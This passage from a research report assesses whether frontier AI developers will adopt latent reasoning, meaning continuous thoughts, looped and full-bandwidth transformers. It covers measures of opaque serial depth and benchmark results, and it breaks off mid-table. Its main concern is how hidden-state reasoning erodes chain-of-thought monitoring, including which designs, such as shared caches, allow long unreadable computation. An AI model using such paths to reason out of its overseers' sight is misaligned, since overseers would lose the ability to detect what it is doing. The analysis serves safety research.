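# Will frontier AI developers adopt latent reasoning? Incentives, obstacles and the outlook to 2027

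## What latent reasoning is and what would count as adopting it

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors of numbers, with no text between the steps. The leading models of 2026 mostly handle hard problems by writing a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, which is a running text of intermediate results, checks and plans. People and monitoring software can read that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as an opportunity for safety, since an overseer can look through the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

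Researchers have built models that do some or all of their intermediate work in vectors instead of text, in the hope of better results or lower cost. There may be no plain yes or no answer to whether the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) will follow them, because the designs differ widely in how much hidden computation they allow. Some add the equivalent of a few dozen layers, while others would let hidden computation run for the length of a whole document.

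### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small neural network that works on one token's vector at a time. A token's hidden state is its vector between two layers. At the top of the stack, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one as the next token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token. The model adds this token to the text and starts the next pass at the first layer with the token's embedding.

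To avoid repeating work, the model stores results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, which the attention blocks read during each new pass. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only layers above the one that produced a cached state can use it. If layer 20 computes something about an earlier token, layer 21 can use it when the model processes the next token, but layers 1 to 20 cannot.

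Developers train a transformer in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Because the text already exists, the model can process every position in a passage at once, which makes transformers efficient to train. Post-training then shapes the model for use, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by writing a CoT and an answer, and training makes high-scoring sequences of tokens more likely. Both phases adjust the model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. Picking a token is an all-or-nothing choice, so gradients cannot flow back through it to the previous forward pass.

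Models write out a CoT because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times one result can build on another. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but some problems do not seem to be solvable by parallel work alone. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. If widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow computation can solve that problem in general, however much it does in parallel.

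A model can get round the limit by writing. Each token it produces enters at the bottom of the stack, where all the layers can work on it afresh, so a model that writes a thousand tokens can carry a calculation through a thousand passes. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the CoT to the working that a person jots down during a hard maths problem. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries carries at most about 17 bits. The hidden state at the top of the stack holds thousands of numbers, and an ordinary transformer discards that state once it has sampled the token.

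Every transformer does some latent reasoning in this sense, since the steps inside one pass are hidden. Developers can also train an ordinary model to compress several written steps into a single pass. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), counts that technique as a form of latent CoT, alongside designs that use continuous tokens and designs that loop through layers. But compressing steps doesn't add layers. Only designs that feed hidden states back to the lower layers could change how much hidden reasoning a model does.

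### Three ways to send hidden states back down

The best-known of these designs, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), replaces written tokens with vectors. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, working largely at Meta, introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The model reads a question in the usual way, and then a special marker switches it into latent mode. In this mode, the model takes the final layer's hidden state after each forward pass and uses it directly as the next input, without sampling a token. Each of these vectors is a continuous thought, and the model can produce several in a row before a closing marker returns it to ordinary writing. Hao and colleagues tried two ways of deciding when to stop, a small classifier and a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, and they used the fixed number.

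Coconut's training starts on examples with a full CoT. At stage k, the researchers replace the first k written steps with continuous thoughts and score the model only on the remaining text. These vectors therefore only have to help the model predict what comes next, and need not encode the deleted sentences. Because there is no sampling step between the thoughts, gradients flow back through the whole chain and tune each vector to be useful in later passes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which instead trains a model to match its hidden states at certain steps to those of a teacher that reasons in words.

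How much written CoT remains in Coconut depends on how many continuous thoughts the model uses. On a logic dataset whose problems need at most six steps, Hao and colleagues could force the model to use from zero to six. With two, it was meant to write out its reasoning from the third step onwards. With larger numbers, it might write only the answer.

Looped transformers still generate text one token at a time, but they run the same block of layers several times before producing each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual example, Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has three parts: a "prelude" of two layers that converts the input into hidden states, a core of four layers that repeats, and a "coda" of two layers that turns the result into token probabilities. The core starts from a random vector.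 On each round it takes in its own previous output and the prelude's output, so the original input remains available throughout. The number of rounds varied at random during training, with an average of about 32, and users can choose it when running the model. At 32 rounds, the model's eight distinct layers are applied a total of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 times.

A looped model still emits a token after every set of loops, so a written CoT can remain complete. Geiping and colleagues present looping as compatible with longer written reasoning, although they partly aimed to make such text less necessary. Looping also doesn't lengthen the sequence the model has to attend to. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with continuous thoughts, which take up positions just as tokens do.

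In the standard arrangement, which *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes, the model's cache stores separate results for every layer in every loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. One way to save memory is to let the loops share a cache. The first loop on a new token can then use what the final loop produced for the previous token, so a hidden result can pass from token to token and go through another full set of loops each time. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, warn that in this variant the length of hidden computation grows with the number of tokens, even if the number of loops per token is small. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

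Wang and colleagues, at Microsoft and two universities, built the full-bandwidth transformer to carry information between tokens by both routes at once. The model samples a token as usual. It also keeps the hidden state from the top of the stack, and combines the two into the next input:

next input = (A × previous top hidden state) ⊙ σ(B × embedding of the sampled token)

A and B are learned matrices, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each number gets through. A reader would still see an ordinary CoT, but could no longer be sure that results had to pass through the text before being processed further. Wang and colleagues point out that writing T tokens with L layers takes roughly T × L sequential layer computations with or without their change. In an ordinary transformer,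 a token interrupts this sequence after every L layers, while their design adds an unbroken vector path alongside the tokens.

| Design | What returns to lower layers | Does a written CoT remain? | Longest hidden run, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The sampled token | Yes | L |
| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | The top hidden state, in place of a token | Only for steps that vectors have not replaced | About L × number of thoughts |
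| Looped transformer, separate caches | The block's own output, within one pass | Yes, if the developer keeps it | L × number of loops, if the whole stack repeats |
| Looped transformer, shared cache | As above, plus late-loop results for earlier tokens | Yes, if the developer keeps it | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The top hidden state and the sampled token together | Yes, beside the hidden path | About L × number of tokens written |

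### Opaque serial depth

The last column of the table roughly measures opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to define precisely. It is the longest run of dependent computing steps that a model can take without passing through something readable. Counting layers is a poor way to measure it because "layer" has no fixed definition. An attention block does more steps in sequence than a simple multiplication, and a new architecture may have no obvious layers.

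Their solution, which comes from complexity theory, is to treat the model as a circuit, a network of elementary gates that each take in at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, because the gates have to add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one total remains. In a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 levels, for a depth of 9. A model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size is capped, because otherwise a huge lookup table would make any model look shallow. Opaque depth is the length of the longest stretch between readable points in the circuit.

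In an ordinary transformer, every token is a point where a person can read the model's intermediate work, so the longest unreadable stretch of computation is a single forward pass. Its depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text and D the size of the hidden state. Making the text ten times longer hardly changes this depth. If the model uses continuous thoughts that nobody can read, the depth is multiplied by the number of thoughts. If a memory carries hidden states from one session to another, the depth has no limit, because a result could go through any number of rounds of hidden computation before anybody saw it.

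This leaves open what "readable" means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through the point, and whether training pushed that point towards human language. Sheffield and colleagues turned the second test into rules. They count a token as readable only if the model started from pretraining on human-understandable material, its outputs are limited to tokens that got their meanings during that pretraining, and no later change makes the model treat those tokens as code for another type of data. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, the depth between "natural-language-rooted" points.

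NLS depth does not rise if reinforcement learning turns a model's CoT into near-gibberish, because the tokens still come from language. It rises steeply if a developer adds invented tokens for the model to reason with, even though each token is as discrete as a word. The full-bandwidth transformer also scores high, despite its complete transcript. Sheffield and colleagues knowingly accepted that the measure misses gibberish so that anyone who knows a model's design and training plan can calculate its NLS depth before training begins. NLS depth therefore measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do. Separate tests are needed for monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

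For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the size of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 94 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 94 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 7,708. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight CoT model above 17,000 and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

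These figures are comparable only when the same people calculated them in the same way. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,490. Redwood Research got 1,954 for the same model, mainly because it let each gate do more. The measure can also be misleading for particular models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeats a minor normalisation routine so often that this alone adds 12,200 to its depth. Yet each run handles only 16 numbers and could hardly support any reasoning. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition.

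These errors are small compared with the differences between designs. In open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in each pass. If that pattern holds and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood estimates that depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping through the whole stack of layers twice doubles depth immediately, and using a thousand continuous thoughts multiplies it by a thousand.

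### Where to draw the line

Well before these measures existed, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a cut-off for a prediction market in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. Roger counts only "heavy" serial operations, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, and ignores the many small steps inside them. A layer has four such operations by this count, two in the attention block and two in the MLP block, and a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 400.

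Under Roger's definition, an AI system "primarily uses text" if it meets two conditions. First, every path of more than 100,000 heavy operations must pass through words or pieces of words that make sense to at least some human readers. Second, the system must use at least a million serial operations to reach its answer, which excludes models that barely reason. The text does not have to describe the reasoning faithfully. For scale, Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal and fire, a human brain performs 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds.

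*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, uses the same definition but lowers the limit from 100,000 to 10,000, because current models perform only up to about 500 heavy operations per pass and a model could far exceed that while still falling short of 100,000. The essay uses the limit to define "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning in long chains of hidden states that people cannot read, so a model with only a few extra loops would not qualify.

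The essay's example is Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 94 layers, and the essay counts five heavy operations in each, three for attention and two for the MLP block, for a total of 470 per pass. A model of this size would need to chain about 22 full passes to reach 10,000 operations without readable text, and about 213 to reach 100,000. With Roger's count of four operations per layer, the figures would be 27 and 266, so the choice of convention makes little difference.

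The 10,000 and 100,000 limits apply only to heavy operations. A 94-layer transformer performs 470 of these per pass, but the formula for NLS depth gave nearly 8,000 for a model with that many layers because it also counts every level of addition inside each operation. Some ordinary models already exceed 10,000 on this circuit scale, and nobody would describe them as reasoning in neuralese.

Under these limits, the number of hidden steps a design runs in a row matters more than what the design is called. Six continuous thoughts on a 94-layer model involve seven passes and 3,290 heavy operations, which is below the stricter limit of 10,000. Looping the whole stack twice, with separate caches, takes 940. Huginn takes about 660 at 32 rounds and would need roughly 500 rounds per token to reach 10,000. A full-bandwidth transformer with 94 layers would cross 10,000 after 22 tokens, about the length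 of a sentence, and 100,000 after 213. A small demonstration of continuous thoughts can therefore be closer to present practice than a model that writes everything down.

### Three levels of adoption and two deadlines

Three levels of adoption follow from this. Each requires a frontier model in actual deployment:

- Level 1, bounded looping: the model reuses layers a small, fixed number of times and still relies on a written CoT.
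- Level 2, long opaque recurrence: the model can reason for thousands of serial steps or more without readable text.
- Level 3, replacement of the CoT: the model does most of its reasoning without readable text.

Bounded looping (level 1) stays close to the present paradigm. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays an argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, because their effective depth is the same. This seems right as long as the cache keeps the loops separate. With a shared cache, a model with only two loops per token could build up a hidden chain across a long text and belong at level 2. A developer's statement about depth per token would not show which kind of model it had built. Level 1 is the only level with a reported case. According to Hashim's account of a report in *The Information*, OpenAI's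 GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers, and the company's chief scientist put its depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Level 2 concerns what a model can do, so a full-bandwidth transformer at frontier scale would reach it even if it printed a normal-looking CoT and most of the useful work still went through the words. "Thousands" of steps is an imprecise threshold. A 94-layer model that looped its whole stack ten times would perform 4,700 heavy operations per token, which is far more than any ordinary transformer performs but less than half the stricter published limit. If a number is needed, 10,000 heavy operations is the sensible threshold for level 2, and 100,000 would leave little room for dispute.

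Level 3 concerns what a model does in practice, and on hard problems it would normally imply level 2. A company that only hides the CoT from customers has not reached level 3, since its staff and monitoring systems can still read the text. A company whose models write in a degraded, half-legible style has not reached it either, although that style would also reduce monitorability.

The deployment condition also excludes any level 2 model that a company builds and uses only for its own research. Redwood Research has proposed that companies share information about architecture and monitorability, including for internal prototypes with near-frontier abilities. Without such disclosure, outsiders have to infer a closed model's design from leaks, official remarks and the model's behaviour. Roger expected this and planned to settle the prediction market based on speculation about architectures.

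"By 2027" could mean by 1 January 2027 or by 31 December 2027. As of early December 2026, the first date is about four weeks away. Any model that reached level 2 or 3 by then would almost certainly have finished most of its training already, so the question would be close to asking what developers have built but not yet announced. The second date is nearly thirteen months away, which is enough time for a developer to begin a new training run and release the result, since such runs rarely last longer than six months, according to the Aether essay.

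## Theory: why hidden computation could outperform written reasoning

In theory, latent reasoning could ease two limits of an ordinary transformer by returning hidden states to the lower layers. The first limit is that a written token carries very little information compared with a hidden state. The second is that a forward pass can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence. It is harder to estimate how much a developer would gain, partly because writing out the reasoning already gets around the second limit and words have advantages of their own.

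### The bandwidth argument

With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, a token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and only when all entries are equally likely. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, so a model would have to write about 7,900 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, to pass on everything that one such vector could hold. The essay *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a version of this argument from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, which calls the restriction to tokens "hugely limiting".

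The calculation leaves out attention, however. When the model works on later tokens, a result from one layer already reaches all the higher layers through the KV cache, without first being reduced to a token. Only the path from later layers back to earlier ones is narrow, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify the CoT as the only thing that crosses it. The token only has to give the lower layers enough to start the next step, because the upper layers can then fetch the details from the cache. Several designs from 2026 widen this path and leave most of the transformer unchanged. Wang and colleagues list three, besides their own, that take the hidden state from a late middle layer at one token and mix it into an early middle layer at the next.

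Greater capacity also doesn't guarantee more useful information. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives the objection that tokens may divide the space of vectors into the categories that matter, which would make the discarded detail superfluous. Passing on only tokens might even help, because the early layers could then specialise in syntax and basic features without having to handle everything accumulated by the final layers. In response, the essay paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler, who finds it strange to think that the best language for machines that can use rich vectors would consist of tokens for the noises people make with their mouths. That intuition seems plausible, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be.

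The Coconut experiments give a rough idea of how much capacity and benefit can differ. They used GPT-2, whose small version has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 790. According to *Reflections on Neuralese*, continuous thoughts cut the number of reasoning tokens to between a third and a tenth for roughly equal performance. The essay warns that there are many reasons the theoretical ratio might not hold in practice.

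A model could use the extra room to keep several options open. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) treats reasoning as a walk through a network of decisions and compares each model with an ideal explorer that gives every valid next step the same probability. The more probability a CoT model concentrates on one step, the further it departs from this ideal, and the distance has no upper limit. Zou and colleagues prove that the distance stays finite for continuous thoughts. But the first result assumes that a CoT model puts very high probability on one option at each step, and it covers only a single chain. They acknowledge that sampling many chains and comparing the answers restores some of the breadth.

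### What a written chain of thought can compute

The argument from serial depth has firmer mathematical support. Without a CoT, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a CoT put them in this class. If standard conjectures hold, TC⁰ excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as checking whether a route connects two points in a network or tracking the state of a simple machine through a long list of instructions.

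*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how far writing extends this range. In its main construction, each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Later passes use attention to find the relevant records and reconstruct the machine's current memory. A model can therefore simulate t steps of computation with t tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) compares short CoTs with looping.

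| Extra computation | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n CoT tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n CoT tokens | Any finite-state machine, a simple machine with a fixed number of states |
| A number of CoT tokens that grows as a power of n | Exactly P, the problems a conventional computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |
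| About log n loops, with no CoT | Any finite-state machine, and whether two points in a network are connected |

The fourth row matters most for adoption. An ordinary transformer can already solve every problem in P if it writes enough tokens, so for those problems hidden computation could only make the work shorter or use less compute. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the number of tokens may still be impractical.

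### Moving the chain into hidden states

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can simulate T steps of CoT with T loops, provided the original model always chooses its most likely token. The looped model needs a few more layers and slightly larger hidden states than the original, and its input ends with T blank slots. In their construction, a counter at each position tracks the loops so that slots holding a finished step stay unchanged. Attention copies the result at one position to the next, where it becomes the input for the following loop. An MLP block imitates choosing a token and looking up its embedding.

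The vectors in this construction hold the same tokens that the original model would have written, so the proof shows that loops can match a CoT, but without reducing the number of sequential steps. A 94-layer model would need 10,000 loops to reproduce a CoT of 10,000 tokens this way, or about 4.7 million heavy operations without readable text. This is far beyond the threshold for long opaque recurrence (level 2).

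A developer could also move only part of the chain of thought (CoT) into hidden computation. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a model that simulates L steps of a machine in L loops, then writes one token recording the machine's latest state. Going from one loop to ten cuts both the number of tokens and the length of text the model must look back over to a tenth. By this reasoning, a model with two loops could halve its CoT and still write down every second step. But the tokens in the construction are machine symbols, and the model needs a cache that already holds the right values. Zhou and Lu don't count the resources needed to fill that cache, and they describe any lessons for real language models as conjectures.

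Larger savings are possible when a problem splits into parts that a model can handle in parallel. To test whether a route connects two points, the looped model of Merrill and Sabharwal first marks every pair of points with a direct link. In each later round, it marks a pair if both points are already linked to the same third point. The length of route it can detect doubles each round, so a network of 1,000 points takes ten rounds, while following the links one by one could take 999 steps. A CoT whose length grew only logarithmically with the size of the network would remain in TC⁰. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) cites this as a strict separation between the two methods when both get about log n steps.

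*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the idea to any calculation that can be drawn as a network of operations. In its constructions, the number of CoT steps grows with the total number of operations, while the number of latent steps grows only with the longest chain of operations that must be done one after another. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds if the model adds pairs in parallel.

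Reducing depth in these ways requires more width. The network test needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 for 2.1 billion. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, more than any computer could process. Xu and Sato's latent models also need more parameters as the calculation grows, and their proofs allow a different model for each input length.

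Some problems probably can't be split up. Working out the output of a large logic circuit, for example, is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P to solve in parallel. Unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists believe, about log n loops won't be enough for these problems. A model would need a long chain of steps, in text or in hidden states.

Xu and Sato also found a task on which written reasoning does better. Some quantities, such as the number of solutions to certain logical formulas, are easy to estimate by testing random candidates. A CoT can do this because the model samples each token at random. Latent steps, as Xu and Sato define them, are deterministic, so if a standard conjecture holds, a CoT can make some estimates efficiently that latent reasoning can't. A developer could probably remove this limit by feeding in random numbers,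 and Huginn's loops already start from a random vector.

### Why words might still be better

Text can stop small errors from building up. Each time a model picks a token, it discards any disturbance too small to change the choice, and the next pass starts from a clean embedding. A continuous thought carries the disturbance forward. Zou and colleagues give a formula for the result:

expected squared error after M steps = dσ² × (1 − λ²ᴹ) / (1 − λ²)

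Here d is the size of the hidden state, σ² is the variance of the noise that each step adds to each number, and λ is the factor by which a step stretches existing errors. If λ is 1.1, the squared error after 20 steps is about 211 times that of a single step. If λ is 0.9, it is about five times as large, and more steps barely increase it. How much error builds up therefore depends on the trained model's λ, but a step that shrinks errors may also shrink small differences that carry information.

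Zou and colleagues' matching theorem for text is close to true by definition, since it considers only noise too weak to change a token. Larger errors change the token and then stay in the CoT, where the model may or may not correct them. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives some experimental support for the basic mechanism. Its method, VITAL, mixes hidden steps with written tokens. When the researchers added noise to a small model's hidden states during maths problems, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut. Numbers made up a much larger share of VITAL's written tokens than of a full CoT, which suggests that writing helps most where a value has to stay exact.

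This argument favors discrete symbols, but they need not be words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes discrete latent tokens that would reduce the build-up of errors and allow ordinary next-token training. A separate decoder would help people interpret them. A developer could therefore get much of the reliability of text from an invented code, though its NLS depth would be higher.

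The case for reasoning in words is that natural language may be a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes away from it make a model worse, even if a very different alternative would be better. *13 Arguments* credits this idea to James Chua, an AI safety researcher. Pretraining text contains an enormous number of arguments, proofs and explanations with their intermediate steps in words, and no similar collection of continuous thoughts exists. A developer could retrain a finished model to reason in vectors, but the retraining might cost more than it saves when the model is used.

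Useful models must also produce emails, essays and code, so a model whose internal concepts were far from human ones would have to translate them before answering. It would gain less from reasoning without writing if its concepts were close to ours. The benefit of hidden reasoning therefore depends in large part on how well human concepts suit difficult reasoning, and nobody knows how well they suit it in machines.

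The training-data argument may weaken as developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer without a written example of how to reach it. According to *13 Arguments*, developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but xAI appeared to have used similar amounts for each with Grok 4 in 2025. However, Sheffield and colleagues note that reinforcement learning mostly searches among behaviours derived from pretraining, so a model that starts out reasoning in words will tend to keep reasoning in something close to words.

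These objections apply most strongly to replacing the CoT (level 3). Bounded looping (level 1) keeps the written steps and most of their benefits. A full-bandwidth transformer (level 2) also keeps the written steps, but nothing in its hidden path discards small errors.

### From possible gains to a training budget

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers to track a changing state. Each doubling of the input length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their most efficient construction. But the models trained on 100 million sequences labeled with the correct state at every token. Ordinary text has no such labels for hidden steps, and Zhou and Lu suspect that pretraining alone would not easily teach these steps when the number of loops is large.

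The theory also doesn't explain why a developer would use bounded looping instead of adding layers. A small, fixed number of loops is still a fixed depth, so a single pass remains within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a looped transformer run to a fixed depth is a special case of an ordinary one in which some layers share weights. A 94-layer model can therefore compute anything that a 47-layer stack can compute in two loops, and it has about twice as many weights in which to store knowledge. In experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, looped models predicted text less well than unlooped models that used equal computation, but did better on some reasoning tasks. Any advantage at level 1 must come from saving memory, learning better reasoning habits or varying the number of loops to suit the problem.

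At levels 2 and 3, the alternative is a longer CoT. *13 Arguments* argues that, in the limit, a model with adaptive hidden computation can do whatever a CoT model can, and can also use long hidden chains when they are more efficient. But developers have limited compute, and what they use to teach a model hidden chains can't be used to train on more data or build a larger ordinary model. The benefit also depends on how much of the work in programming, mathematics or research can be done in parallel, which the theorems don't cover. A developer would have to train both kinds of model with the same amount of compute to find out which performs better.

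## Experiments: how much trained models gain

Researchers rarely ran that test before 2026. Early experiments used very small models or compared looped models with ordinary ones that did far less computation. These experiments showed that models can learn to reason in hidden states, but gave little evidence on whether a developer should use its computing budget that way.

### Continuous thoughts in small models

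Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it separately on three sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories, and ProsQA has more false trails, so a solver has to plan ahead. By the last stage of training, the model used six continuous thoughts and wrote only the answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens (including continuous thoughts) in brackets.

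| Method, all on GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's staged training, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Coconut's staged training, blank "pause" tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

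On ProsQA, Coconut beat a written CoT by almost 20 points with less than a third of the tokens. However, GPT-2 did nearly as well without any continuous thoughts, as long as the training removed the written steps in stages (last two rows). Most of the gain therefore came from the training schedule. The written CoT was also a weak baseline on these puzzles, scoring less than a point higher than answering directly.

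GSM8K is a better test of the latent thoughts. Accuracy was ten points higher with them than with blank tokens, and it rose steadily as Hao and colleagues raised the number of thoughts per written step from zero to one to two. Coconut still scored nearly nine points lower than a written CoT.

Coconut also needed written solutions to learn from. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model to use continuous thoughts from the start, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, below the score for answering without any reasoning. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need written solutions, called Abstract Token Curriculum. It starts with easy problems, gradually makes them harder, and scores the model only on its answers. In tests on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), finding routes through a network and adding long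 numbers, it matched or beat continuous-thought methods that learn from intermediate steps.

This means a developer could try to replace the CoT (level 3) by rewarding correct answers, without first collecting written solutions. But these tasks have an obvious scale of difficulty, such as the number of digits, whereas a developer would have to construct one for software engineering or scientific research.

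### Looped models against larger ordinary ones

Huginn was the first looped language model of its size. Geiping and colleagues trained its 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. When it ran 32 loops and wrote out its working, it solved 34.8% of GSM8K problems. A July 2024 model from the open OLMo series, with 7 billion parameters and over three times as much training text, solved 28.9%. Its successor, OLMo 2, solved 61.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores 25%, Huginn scored 31.4% and OLMo 2 scored 60.6%.

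Huginn had half as many parameters as the OLMo models, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. They also trained a twin on the same data, with the same layers but only one pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the twin 1.8%. However, Huginn applied about 132 layers to each token, while the twin applied only eight. The result shows that a model can learn to use extra loops, but an ordinary model with more layers might have used the same computation better.

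Huginn's loops did not replace its written reasoning either. In a test reported in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), researchers told Huginn not to write out its working. Its GSM8K accuracy stayed well below what it achieved with a written CoT, however many loops they tried.

Later in 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of looped models from several universities and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their whole stack of layers four times, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu and colleagues report that the models match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively, on most benchmarks.

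The scores support this only in part. The larger Ouro beat Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 90.9% to 62.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 55.7% to 53.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It lost 78.7% to 84.8% on HumanEval, a test of short programs. After further training on long written solutions, it scored 64.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 73.0% for Qwen3-8B. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 50.3% against Qwen3-8B's 66.7%.

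Ouro runs four loops, so it counts as bounded looping (level 1). The larger model applies 192 layers to each token, or about 960 heavy operations. Running more loops does not make it more powerful. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard science and maths problems, fell from 76.4% at the four loops it was trained with to 39.3% at eight.

However, a small change in how Ouro stores its results could alter its level. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues had all four loops of the smaller model read only the last loop's cache during text generation. Its GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 78.8%, and its MATH-500 score fell by two points. This shared-cache arrangement would by design make the model capable of long opaque recurrence (level 2), though its training did not teach it to use that path.

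The most impressive scores for a small looped model come from *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. The model has 3 billion parameters outside its embeddings, runs its stack twice, and trained on 28 trillion tokens. Its developers compared it with Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma4-12B:

| Benchmark | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B |
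|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 63.6 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working at a command line) | 44.1 | 29.2 | 21.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.4 | 81.7 | 78.8 |
| IF-Bench (following complex instructions) | 54.6 | 54.1 | 73.5 |

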